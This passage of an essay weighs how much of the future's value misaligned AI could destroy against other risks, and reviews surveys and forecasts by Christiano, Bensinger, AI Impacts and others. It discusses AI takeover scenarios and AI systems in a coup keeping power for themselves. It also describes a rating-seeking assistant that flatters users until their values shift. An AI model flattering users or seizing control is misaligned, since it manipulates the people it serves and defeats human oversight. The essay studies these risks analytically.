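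In *Mitigating Extinction Risk Isn't The Only Reason to Work on AI*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that nearly every past society did something horrendous without recognising it, and that it would be suspicious if this had stopped thirty years ago. Factory farming is the obvious present-day candidate, but Bentham's Bulldog worries more about wild animals, many of which die young from hunger, disease or predators. Most people would be glad to end factory farming if it were easy, but they want to keep nature as it is and might spread its suffering to other planets.

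He thinks the world loses more expected value through moral error than through extinction. He also points out that misaligned AI could disempower people without killing them, so his comparison with extinction is not quite a comparison with misaligned AI. The historical argument supports the claim that people will probably make serious mistakes, but gives less evidence about how long the mistakes will last. People eventually abolished slavery in most places, and a mistake that lasts a few centuries removes very little of the value of a billion-year future.

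Forethought's *Better Futures* series, which includes *No Easy Eutopia*, uses this to compare priorities. With MacAskill's illustrative numbers, making surviving futures as good as possible would gain 36 times as much as preventing every disaster. If the chance of survival were 99% and surviving futures reached only 1% of the best feasible value, the ratio would be almost 10,000. But MacAskill concludes only that the two kinds of work deserve roughly similar priority. His main doubt is whether anyone can do much to improve surviving futures, and nobody has shown that they can.

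The definition of value is easier to dispute. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their conclusion isn't intuitively obvious. If it is right, then for many futures that seem wonderful, people should give up the certainty of that future for a 60% chance of a near-best one and a 40% chance of extinction. I suspect most people would refuse. By this definition, someone who refuses for the future's sake must think the wonderful future is worth at least 60% as much as the near-best one, so moral error would lose at most 40% of the value. But people might refuse because they don't want to die, which isn't evidence about the value of distant galaxies.

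*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that multiplying many factors may lead to implausible conclusions. With hundreds of factors, the average future could be worth only 10⁻²⁰ as much as a near-best one. For example, 200 factors that each reach 80% multiply to about 4 × 10⁻²⁰. Improving surviving futures would then be astronomically more important than ensuring survival, even if improving them were extremely difficult.

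The factors probably aren't independent, though. Suppose a society has an even chance of answering each of ten questions correctly. If the answers are independent, its chance of getting all ten right is about one in a thousand. If they all depend on whether the society reflects carefully, the chance is one in two. How much value moral error destroys therefore depends heavily on whether a society that judges one question well tends to judge the others well.

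The best futures may be easy to reach if people aim for them, even if very few possible futures are that good. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives the example of flight. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them. Bentham's Bulldog doubts that enough people will aim for the best future, because many people who believe they should give up meat still eat it, and a world leader whose AI recommended filling the universe with happy digital minds would probably ignore the advice.

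The same series has also been criticized for leaving out futures worse than extinction. MacAskill partly answers this in draft work. He estimates that suffering and other bad things should count roughly four to ten times as much as comparable good things, but he expects people to miss opportunities for good more often than they create great evils. He still leans toward working on the missed opportunities, though he says he is far from certain.

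Nearly everyone in the common-sense utopia wants it, unlike the paperclips, so someone who measures value by what people currently want could deny that it has lost any. MacAskill writes in terms of correct moral views, but he thinks people who don't believe in moral facts can substitute what they would prefer after ideal reflection. To see a loss in this utopia, they would still need to believe that such reflection would greatly change what they want.

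### Corruption of values by well-meaning AI

Christiano's definition counts an AI system as aligned if it tries to do what its user wants, even if it also changes what the user wants. In the discussion of his *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, a critic argued that well-meaning AI could corrupt human values, and that this was about as dangerous as badly motivated AI. The critic put the chance of each at more than 20% if superhuman AI arrived within 20 "subjective" years, which measure how much thinking gets done rather than calendar time.

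Christiano and the critic disagreed partly about what could be lost. Christiano normally described the problem in terms of a society whose values will change and which has preferences about how they change. The critic compared this to saying that mathematicians have preferences about how their beliefs change, when in fact they want their beliefs to be true. If people have true values that they could fail to discover, an AI that helps them become whatever they currently wish to become might help them make a terrible mistake.

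Christiano replied by sketching an argument for the critic's view. Human values may have become robust against the kinds of change that occur in nature, but not against the new kinds that AI brings. A single generation of such change might halve the value of the future. He thought there was perhaps an even chance that AI would speed up these changes much more than it sped up people's understanding of how to prevent them. Several generations' worth of change could then happen before anyone knew what to do about it.

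He had two main doubts. The first was that people who cared about their values could probably protect them if they had aligned AI. In an extreme case, someone could live apart from the world, reflect at their own pace, and take control of their resources once they felt ready. The second was that most people don't care how their values change, so he didn't think a lack of knowledge was the main obstacle. Overall, he guessed that working on the problem would do about a tenth as much good as working on the motives of AI.

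The critic asked how this could fit with a loss of only 2% from corrupted values, which the critic took to be Christiano's estimate. If people don't care enough to protect their values, the loss might be large but hard to prevent. The objection seems fair. Christiano's factor of ten is about how much good the work would do, so it doesn't show that corrupted values would destroy only a tenth as much value as misaligned AI.

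By 2021 Christiano sounded more worried. He told Filan that, apart from misalignment, the risk from the early transition to AI that scared him most was that people's thinking about what they want would go wrong. He said society gets few attempts at this, and people who have been led astray will be happy with where they ended up. If he learned that a world with AI and a world without it had reached different views of what is good, he wouldn't know which was right, and both would scare him.

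MacAskill thinks shaping the personalities of AI systems may be one of the best ways to influence this. People already ask these systems for therapy and political information, and a few companies decide what they are like. He wants AI to help users think about their values and about other people without promoting a particular moral view. Wiblin said many people would find this creepy, since an assistant might slant its answers to make users better people. A perfectly obedient assistant avoids that problem, but it may help users avoid every argument they dislike.

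If AI corrupted people's values, it could be very hard to tell whether the cause was misalignment or an honest effort to help. A misaligned assistant that had learned to seek high ratings might flatter its users until they held whatever opinions made them easy to please. An aligned assistant might do much the same because its users kept asking for reassurance. Both groups of users would end up with similar opinions, but better alignment would prevent only the harm done by the first assistant.

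### War and failed coordination

A war that people recover from destroys very little of the future's value over a billion years, unless it changes who controls the future. Competition without war could destroy more. Bentham's Bulldog fears that rival powers in space will have to use their resources for fighting or rapid expansion, much as in Assadi's evolutionary future.

Failed coordination also helps explain how misaligned AI could take over. In 2019 Christiano considered a case where nobody has found a principled way to align AI and trial and error has also failed badly. He still put the chance of a good outcome above one in three, because people might recognise the danger and hold back. If only a few groups could afford the tens of billions of dollars needed to build such systems, they could talk to each other and perhaps agree on rules and ways to enforce them.

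Christiano knew people who were far more confident than he was, in both directions. Some thought that nobody would knowingly deploy a system that might kill everyone. Others thought that if someone with $1 billion could press a button and wreck the world, somebody would. He said he knew too little about the facts to accept either view.

If restraint would save the world in a third of these cases, then in the rest people build systems that they can't align and can't agree not to build. Either better alignment or a treaty that everyone kept would have prevented the loss. As in Grace's story about Bob, there is no reason to attribute the loss only to the machines and not also to the people who failed to agree.

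Christiano thinks that most of the dangers in a world sped up by AI will be problems for the civilisation that humanity becomes, which AI systems will largely run and can help to protect. People now have to deal with the dangers that come before AI is capable enough to help. By this reasoning, a nuclear war in the first few years of the transition would be an alternative to misalignment as a cause of lost value, while a war many generations of AI systems later would be more an indication of how well the transition went.

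### Extinction from other causes

MacAskill puts the chance of near-total loss this century at less than 20%, counting both extinction and AI takeover. By Ord's estimate, natural disasters account for very little of that. Engineered diseases are a more plausible threat, and AI could add to it, partly by obeying its users. Current models refuse requests for the design of smallpox, as MacAskill mentions, but an AI that did whatever its user wanted would provide it.

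Christiano guessed that if people died out, the lizards in his thought experiment would more likely than not learn to travel through space while the Earth could still support them. If, to use invented numbers, they had a 60% chance of succeeding and their civilisation would be worth half as much as a human one, the future would keep 30% of its expected value. After an AI takeover, another species would probably not get this chance, because the machines would still be there.

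Christiano thought that anything able to kill every human would probably also destroy most of the Earth's ecosystem. He allowed for a few exceptions, such as a terrorist releasing a disease that killed only people or large animals.

### Why the losses can't be added

Each of these outcomes can prevent another. An extinct civilisation can't mistreat digital minds, and a tyrant with perfect control of every computer may stop anyone from building a misaligned AI. So removing one danger still leaves the world exposed to the others.

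Suppose misaligned AI has a 20% chance of taking over, a human ruler has a 20% chance of seizing power, and people otherwise stay free. Suppose also that either takeover leaves a future worth nothing, and that moral error leaves free people with half the value of the best feasible future. If people prevent one outcome, its probability is divided among the others in proportion to their existing probabilities. All these numbers are invented.

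| What people prevent | Expected value | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.30 | None |
| AI takeover | 0.375 | 0.075 |
| Human seizure of power | 0.375 | 0.075 |
| Both takeovers | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Moral error | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| All three | 1.00 | 0.70 |

The gains from preventing each cause alone add up to 0.45, but the total shortfall is 0.70. Recovering the other 0.25 requires preventing more than one cause. Preventing AI takeover alone gains 0.075. Preventing it after the other two causes have been dealt with gains 0.25, mainly because every world saved is then a very good one. A person could quote either figure as the loss from misaligned AI, although the second is more than three times the first.

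Worlds that people save from disaster may also be worse than average, a point MacAskill borrows from Philip Trammell. A world that comes close to destroying itself is more likely to be badly coordinated and poorly run, so it will probably waste more of its future if it survives. This lowers the value of preventing a disaster, whether an AI takeover or a pandemic.

A human seizure of power can look attractive if it would prevent an AI takeover. For example, a ruler might preserve 90% of the value of a free human future, while an AI takeover would preserve none. If the chance of an AI takeover is 20%, staying free preserves 80% of that value on average, so a ruler who reliably prevented the takeover would be an improvement. The argument works whenever the chance of an AI takeover is above 10%, or above 50% if the ruler would preserve only half the value.

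A comment on *AI-enabled coups* gives two good reasons to distrust this argument. First, if AI systems conquered a country on one person's orders and then handed that person the power, alignment would seem to be working, so an AI takeover would already have been less likely in that world. Second, someone attempting such a coup has to trust AI systems with the power to carry it out, with few people available to keep them in check. If there is a 30% chance that the systems keep the power for themselves, the ruler who would have preserved 90% of the future's value preserves only 63% on average, less than the 80% people could have expected without him.

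## What researchers and forecasters estimate

The 20% chance of AI takeover invented for these examples is close to what several people who study the subject have guessed. But hardly any published figures are estimates of how much of the future's value misaligned AI will destroy. Most are probabilities that people will die or lose control, and some are only dates.

### Bensinger's two questions

The closest match is a survey by Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. For *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (2021), Bensinger sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk and got 44 replies. Both questions asked how likely it was that the future's overall value would be "drastically less than it could have been". The first asked about this happening because humanity did not do enough technical AI safety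 research, and the median answer was 20% (mean about 30%). The second asked about it happening because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them wanted or intended, and the median was 30% (mean about 40%).

For the first question, Bensinger wanted people to compare our world with one that made a huge effort, such as ten thousand top researchers working together for 200 subjective years before anyone built human-level AI. He asked both questions because someone might expect misalignment to ruin the future even after all that work. One person answered 20% to the first question and 90% to the second, explaining that enough technical research was necessary but far from sufficient.

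The second question fits the claim well because it covers lost value and names misalignment as the cause. However, it asks for the probability of a drastic loss, not the expected size of the loss, and respondents disagreed about what "drastically less than it could have been" meant. One pointed out that the phrase could describe a wonderful future that might have been far better, or a destroyed world. This respondent answered 20% as a compromise, but would have given a higher probability for the first meaning and a lower one for the second.

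Others gave two numbers for two readings:

- One answered 50%, but this included futures in which people never develop advanced AI and so never come close to the best they could achieve. On a narrower reading the answer was about 15%.
- One answered 56% for AI doing things that are bad for the future. The literal question got 38%, because deployers may want bad things, in which case disobedient AI could be an improvement.
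- One answered 96%, but only 85% if deployers who didn't care what happened couldn't be said to have intended anything else.

Another respondent's 50% included futures where human preferences are so easily shaped that AI can only turn them into something arbitrary and then satisfy them. Those futures are closer to well-meaning AI corrupting human values than to a takeover. Someone else thought a lot depended on whether "wanted" referred to people's current values or their values after reflection.

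Even so, the typical answer of 30% supports the weak reading if a "drastic" loss means losing at least a third of the future's value, since the expected loss is then at least 10%. The strong reading requires an answer above 50%, which at least nine of the 44 people gave, including the person who would have said 38% to the literal question.

The results depend heavily on who answered, though. The MIRI employees who replied averaged 80% on the second question, while people who named a different employer averaged 28%. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* compared the results with about 15 earlier estimates and ranked them roughly fourth highest. In 2017, Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would answer more than 10% to something like the first question. In the survey, 11 of the 19 people from those organisations (58%)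 did.

### A broader question with lower answers

Carlier, Clarke and Schuett ran a similar survey that year, and 75 of the 135 researchers they wrote to replied. They asked about an existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. This covers misuse as well as misalignment. They also meant it to cover a nuclear war that aligned AI would have prevented, though they admitted that respondents may not have realised this.

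The answers were lower than Bensinger's, with a median of 10% and a mean of 23%, even though the question covers more and so should have produced higher ones. Part of the reason may be that only one of the 43 people who named an employer worked at MIRI, compared with 5 of 27 in Bensinger's survey. The format may also have mattered. Bensinger let people write any number, whereas this survey offered a list that started at 0.0001% and had fourteen options below 10% but only two above 90%. And "existential catastrophe" may sound less likely than a future that is "drastically less" valuable than it could have been.

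Respondents also assumed that a catastrophe had happened and divided the probability among five scenarios and an "other" category. Three of the scenarios involved misaligned AI taking control, one from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and two, the whimper and the bang, from Christiano's *What failure looks like*. The median respondent gave these three a combined 50%. If misaligned AI accounts for half of the average 23%, that is nearly 12%, which supports the weak reading only if such a catastrophe destroys almost everything.

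The medians for the five scenarios were all between 10% and 12.5%, though respondents didn't necessarily think the scenarios equally likely. For every scenario, at least one person gave 70% or more, and 77% of respondents gave 5% or less to at least one scenario. The median respondent rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

### Christiano's numbers

In 2021 Christiano gave Filan a figure of 10% to 20% for the expected loss of value. In 2023 he said on a podcast that there was perhaps a 10% to 20% chance of an AI takeover in which many or most people die, according to Fortune's *OpenAI’s former top safety researcher says there’s a ‘10 to 20% chance’* (2023). The second figure is the probability of a takeover rather than an expected loss, so it doesn't confirm the first. On the same podcast he put the overall chance of "doom" soon after human-level AI at up to 50%.

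Christiano (2023), in *My views on “doom”*, separates these outcomes. By powerful AI he means AI that makes human labour obsolete.

- He gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover. Of this, 15 points were for systems that humans build and 7 for smarter systems that those systems build later.
- He gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI. Takeover accounted for 11 points, and the rest came from other dangers in a world that AI had speeded up.
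- He gave a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within those ten years.

So in about half of the takeovers he imagined, most people survive. He defined a takeover as a world governed by AI systems that neither share our values nor care much about helping us. He expected such a future to be pretty bad on average, but said it might not be objectively terrible. If takeovers destroy 45% to 90% of the future's value, a 22% chance of one gives an expected loss of about 10% to 20%, the same as his 2021 guess.

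Christiano thought nearly all the takeover risk fell within the ten years, so takeover accounts for about 22 points of his 46%, or slightly less than half. The other 24 points cover other ways humanity could ruin its prospects.

He warned that these figures have "0.5 significant figures", and that he might say 50% one day and 66% or 33% the next. A gap of a few points between his estimates from different years therefore doesn't show that he changed his mind.

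His estimates of how soon a takeover might happen have become much more alarming. In September 2026, a day after he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, he wrote of a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control in the very near term, as Raj reported in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. His 2023 estimate of 22% had no deadline, but Inc. Russia reports that he has since put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three.

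In his November lectures, Christiano spoke of a "high risk" of takeover within three years, but said that no model or record of similar events could show whether the right number was 10%, 50% or 90%. He thought the chance would be "something like a coin flip" if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, but hoped it was much lower in practice because people would be more careful. In 2023 he had also guessed a 50% chance of takeover by systems that humans build if nobody tried to avoid it. The two conditions aren't identical, but he seems to have changed his mind much less about how dangerous careless development would be than about how soon the danger will arrive.

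Another of his recent figures concerns only what AI will be able to do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Patel's summary that, unless development slows, there is a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. Such a system might still be aligned, or people might keep it under control.

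### The largest surveys

Most of the people in the 2021 surveys worked on AI risk for a living. AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace, who wrote the story about Bob and his business software, surveys the wider field. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the group surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. It asked some of them how likely future progress in AI was to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

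AI Impacts collected answers for its latest survey in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. The median answer to this question had risen to 10% and the mean to 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51% of respondents answered at least 10%, and 26% answered at least 25%.

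The median's doubling from 5% to 10% overstates the change in opinion, since the mean rose by only about two points. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump that far when only a few of them change their minds. In the journal version of the 2023 survey, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, had already given at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

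This question matches the claim less closely than Bensinger's does. If a terrorist used AI to design a plague that killed everyone, that would count, even though the AI had obeyed him. A dull or unjust future that people had chosen for themselves wouldn't count, however much value it wasted. Respondents also didn't say how much value would remain if humanity lost power without dying out.

They were also less worried about misaligned AI than about several other dangers over the next thirty years. Portfolio reports that 46% thought powerful AI with badly set goals deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 83% for the spread of false information and around 70% for authoritarian control of populations. But someone can worry more about misinformation because it is nearly certain and still think misaligned AI would do far more damage.

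After the extinction figure, the survey's best-known result is its forecast of a 50% chance that, by 2042, machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. When AI Impacts asked instead when people could automate every occupation, the answer was 2098. Tasks and occupations aren't quite the same, but 56 years is an enormous gap between answers about such similar achievements. Neither date is an estimate of lost value, but the gap shows how far wording can move an answer, which is a reason for caution about the extinction figure too.

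### Who replies

AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations for the latest survey and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%. It analysed 1,580 of these after excluding replies from people it had invited by mistake. If the researchers who didn't reply would have given answers half as high on average as those who did, the mean for everyone would be about 10% instead of 18%.

Some critics think the survey attracts worried people. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich read the 2023 questions and declined to take part because he thought many of them assumed the perspective of "AI-doomers", according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Tim van Erven took part but later regretted it, and complained that the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face objected that AI Impacts had left out the main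 conferences on AI ethics.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* has a good reply to the worry about self-selection. The 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. People who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median, 5%, as everyone else, so enthusiasts for AI safety can't have produced that result. But this also makes the figure less authoritative, because the typical answer was no different among researchers who had studied the subject.

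The sample may also be biased in the other direction. Portfolio notes that it probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds its names. These researchers know the most about the newest systems, though they also have money and careers at stake.

Self-selection can have a large effect on survey results when nobody tries to limit it. People who attend a public event about extinction are presumably more worried about it than most. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience at one such event, at Harvard, answered a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question before the talks began. Their mean answer was 50.5%, about three times that of the AI researchers.

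People can also agree on a number because they have heard it before. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes asking 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question. The paper treats their answers as probably repeating training data, including published polls of experts, rather than as independent judgements. Researchers who have often seen "10%" in headlines may also be repeating it.

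### Forecasts about deaths

Several recent forecasts concern only how many people will die. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs panels of experts and skilled forecasters, asked about catastrophes that kill more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that, if AI advances rapidly by 2030, the median expert gives a 10% chance of an AI-related catastrophe of this kind by 2100 and a 15% chance of one from any cause.

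A disaster that killed 800 million people would be the worst in history, but the survivors might recover and still have a very good future. A takeover that left everyone alive but powerless wouldn't count toward the panel's figure. The figure is also conditional on rapid progress, so it isn't the panel's overall estimate of the danger.

A study by MIT FutureTech and the MIT AI Risk Initiative used a much lower threshold. Its 272 experts counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. They judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause such a catastrophe by 2030, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. Hurricane Katrina cost more than $100 billion, so a catastrophe by this definition could leave the long-run future almost untouched.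 The same article cites an estimate from an earlier Forecasting Research Institute tournament that AI has about a 3% chance of causing human extinction this century.

Prominent individuals tend to give higher estimates of extinction risk. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, said he personally thought there was more than a 10% chance of extinction within the next decade (Klainerman, *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, 2026). The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance within a decade didn't seem unreasonable, but also that "nobody knows how to estimate it" (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, 2026).

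### Which reading the figures bear on

A probability can support the weak reading only if the outcome is bad enough to bring the expected loss to about 10% of the future's value. If the probability is 30%, the outcome has to destroy a third of that value. At 22% it has to destroy 45%, at 15% two thirds, and at 10% all of it.

| Source | What the figure measures | Answer | Reading it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
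| Bensinger, 2021 | Chance of a drastic loss of value because AI doesn't do what its deployers wanted | Median 30%, mean 40% | Weak |
| Bensinger, 2021 | Chance of the same loss from too little technical safety research | Median 20%, mean 30% | Weak, less directly |
| Carlier, Clarke and Schuett, 2021 | Chance of an existential catastrophe that different decisions about AI would have prevented | Median 10%, mean 23% | Weak, if misalignment causes about half |
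| Christiano to Filan, 2021 | Expected share of value lost by failing to align AI | 10% to 20% | Weak |
| Christiano, 2023 | Chance of an AI takeover | 22% | Weak |
| Christiano, 2023 | Chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future | 46% | Neither, because it includes other causes |
| AI Impacts, reported by Portfolio | Chance of extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | Median 10%, mean 18.3% | Weak, if misalignment causes most of it |
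| AI Impacts, reported by Portfolio | Year when machines are 50% likely to outdo people at every task | 2042 | Neither |
| Christiano, reported by Inc. Russia | Chance of a catastrophic loss of control within three years | 15% | Weak |
| Christiano, November 2026 | Chance of takeover if developers build AI as fast and easily as they can | About 50% | Strong, but only just, and only in that case |
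| Forecasting Research Institute | Chance that an AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% of people by 2100, given rapid progress | Median 10% | Neither |
| IDM on the MIT study | Chance of a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar harm by 2030 | Over 10% for 18 of 24 risks | Neither |

None of the typical answers for the world as it is reaches 50%, so they can't support the strong reading unless AI systems would create something worse than extinction. Some people hold the strong reading, including several of Bensinger's respondents, but they are a minority even among people who work on AI risk.

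The mean estimates support the weak reading more than the medians do. If all respondents are equally likely to be right, the mean is the better guide to expected loss, because the few who expect disaster add a great deal to that loss. The median AI Impacts respondent, who gave 10%, would accept the weak reading only if they thought that misaligned AI caused all of the danger and that the outcome would be worth nothing. At the mean of 18.3%, the weak reading would hold if misalignment caused all of the danger and the outcome destroyed 55% of the future's value.

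Only two of these sources indicate how AI compares with other causes of loss, and their estimates seem to conflict, though they cover different outcomes. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel attributes about two thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, counting only disasters that kill hundreds of millions of people. Takeover made up slightly less than half of the 46% risk that Christiano estimated in 2023, which also included futures in which nearly everyone survives but humanity takes a bad course.
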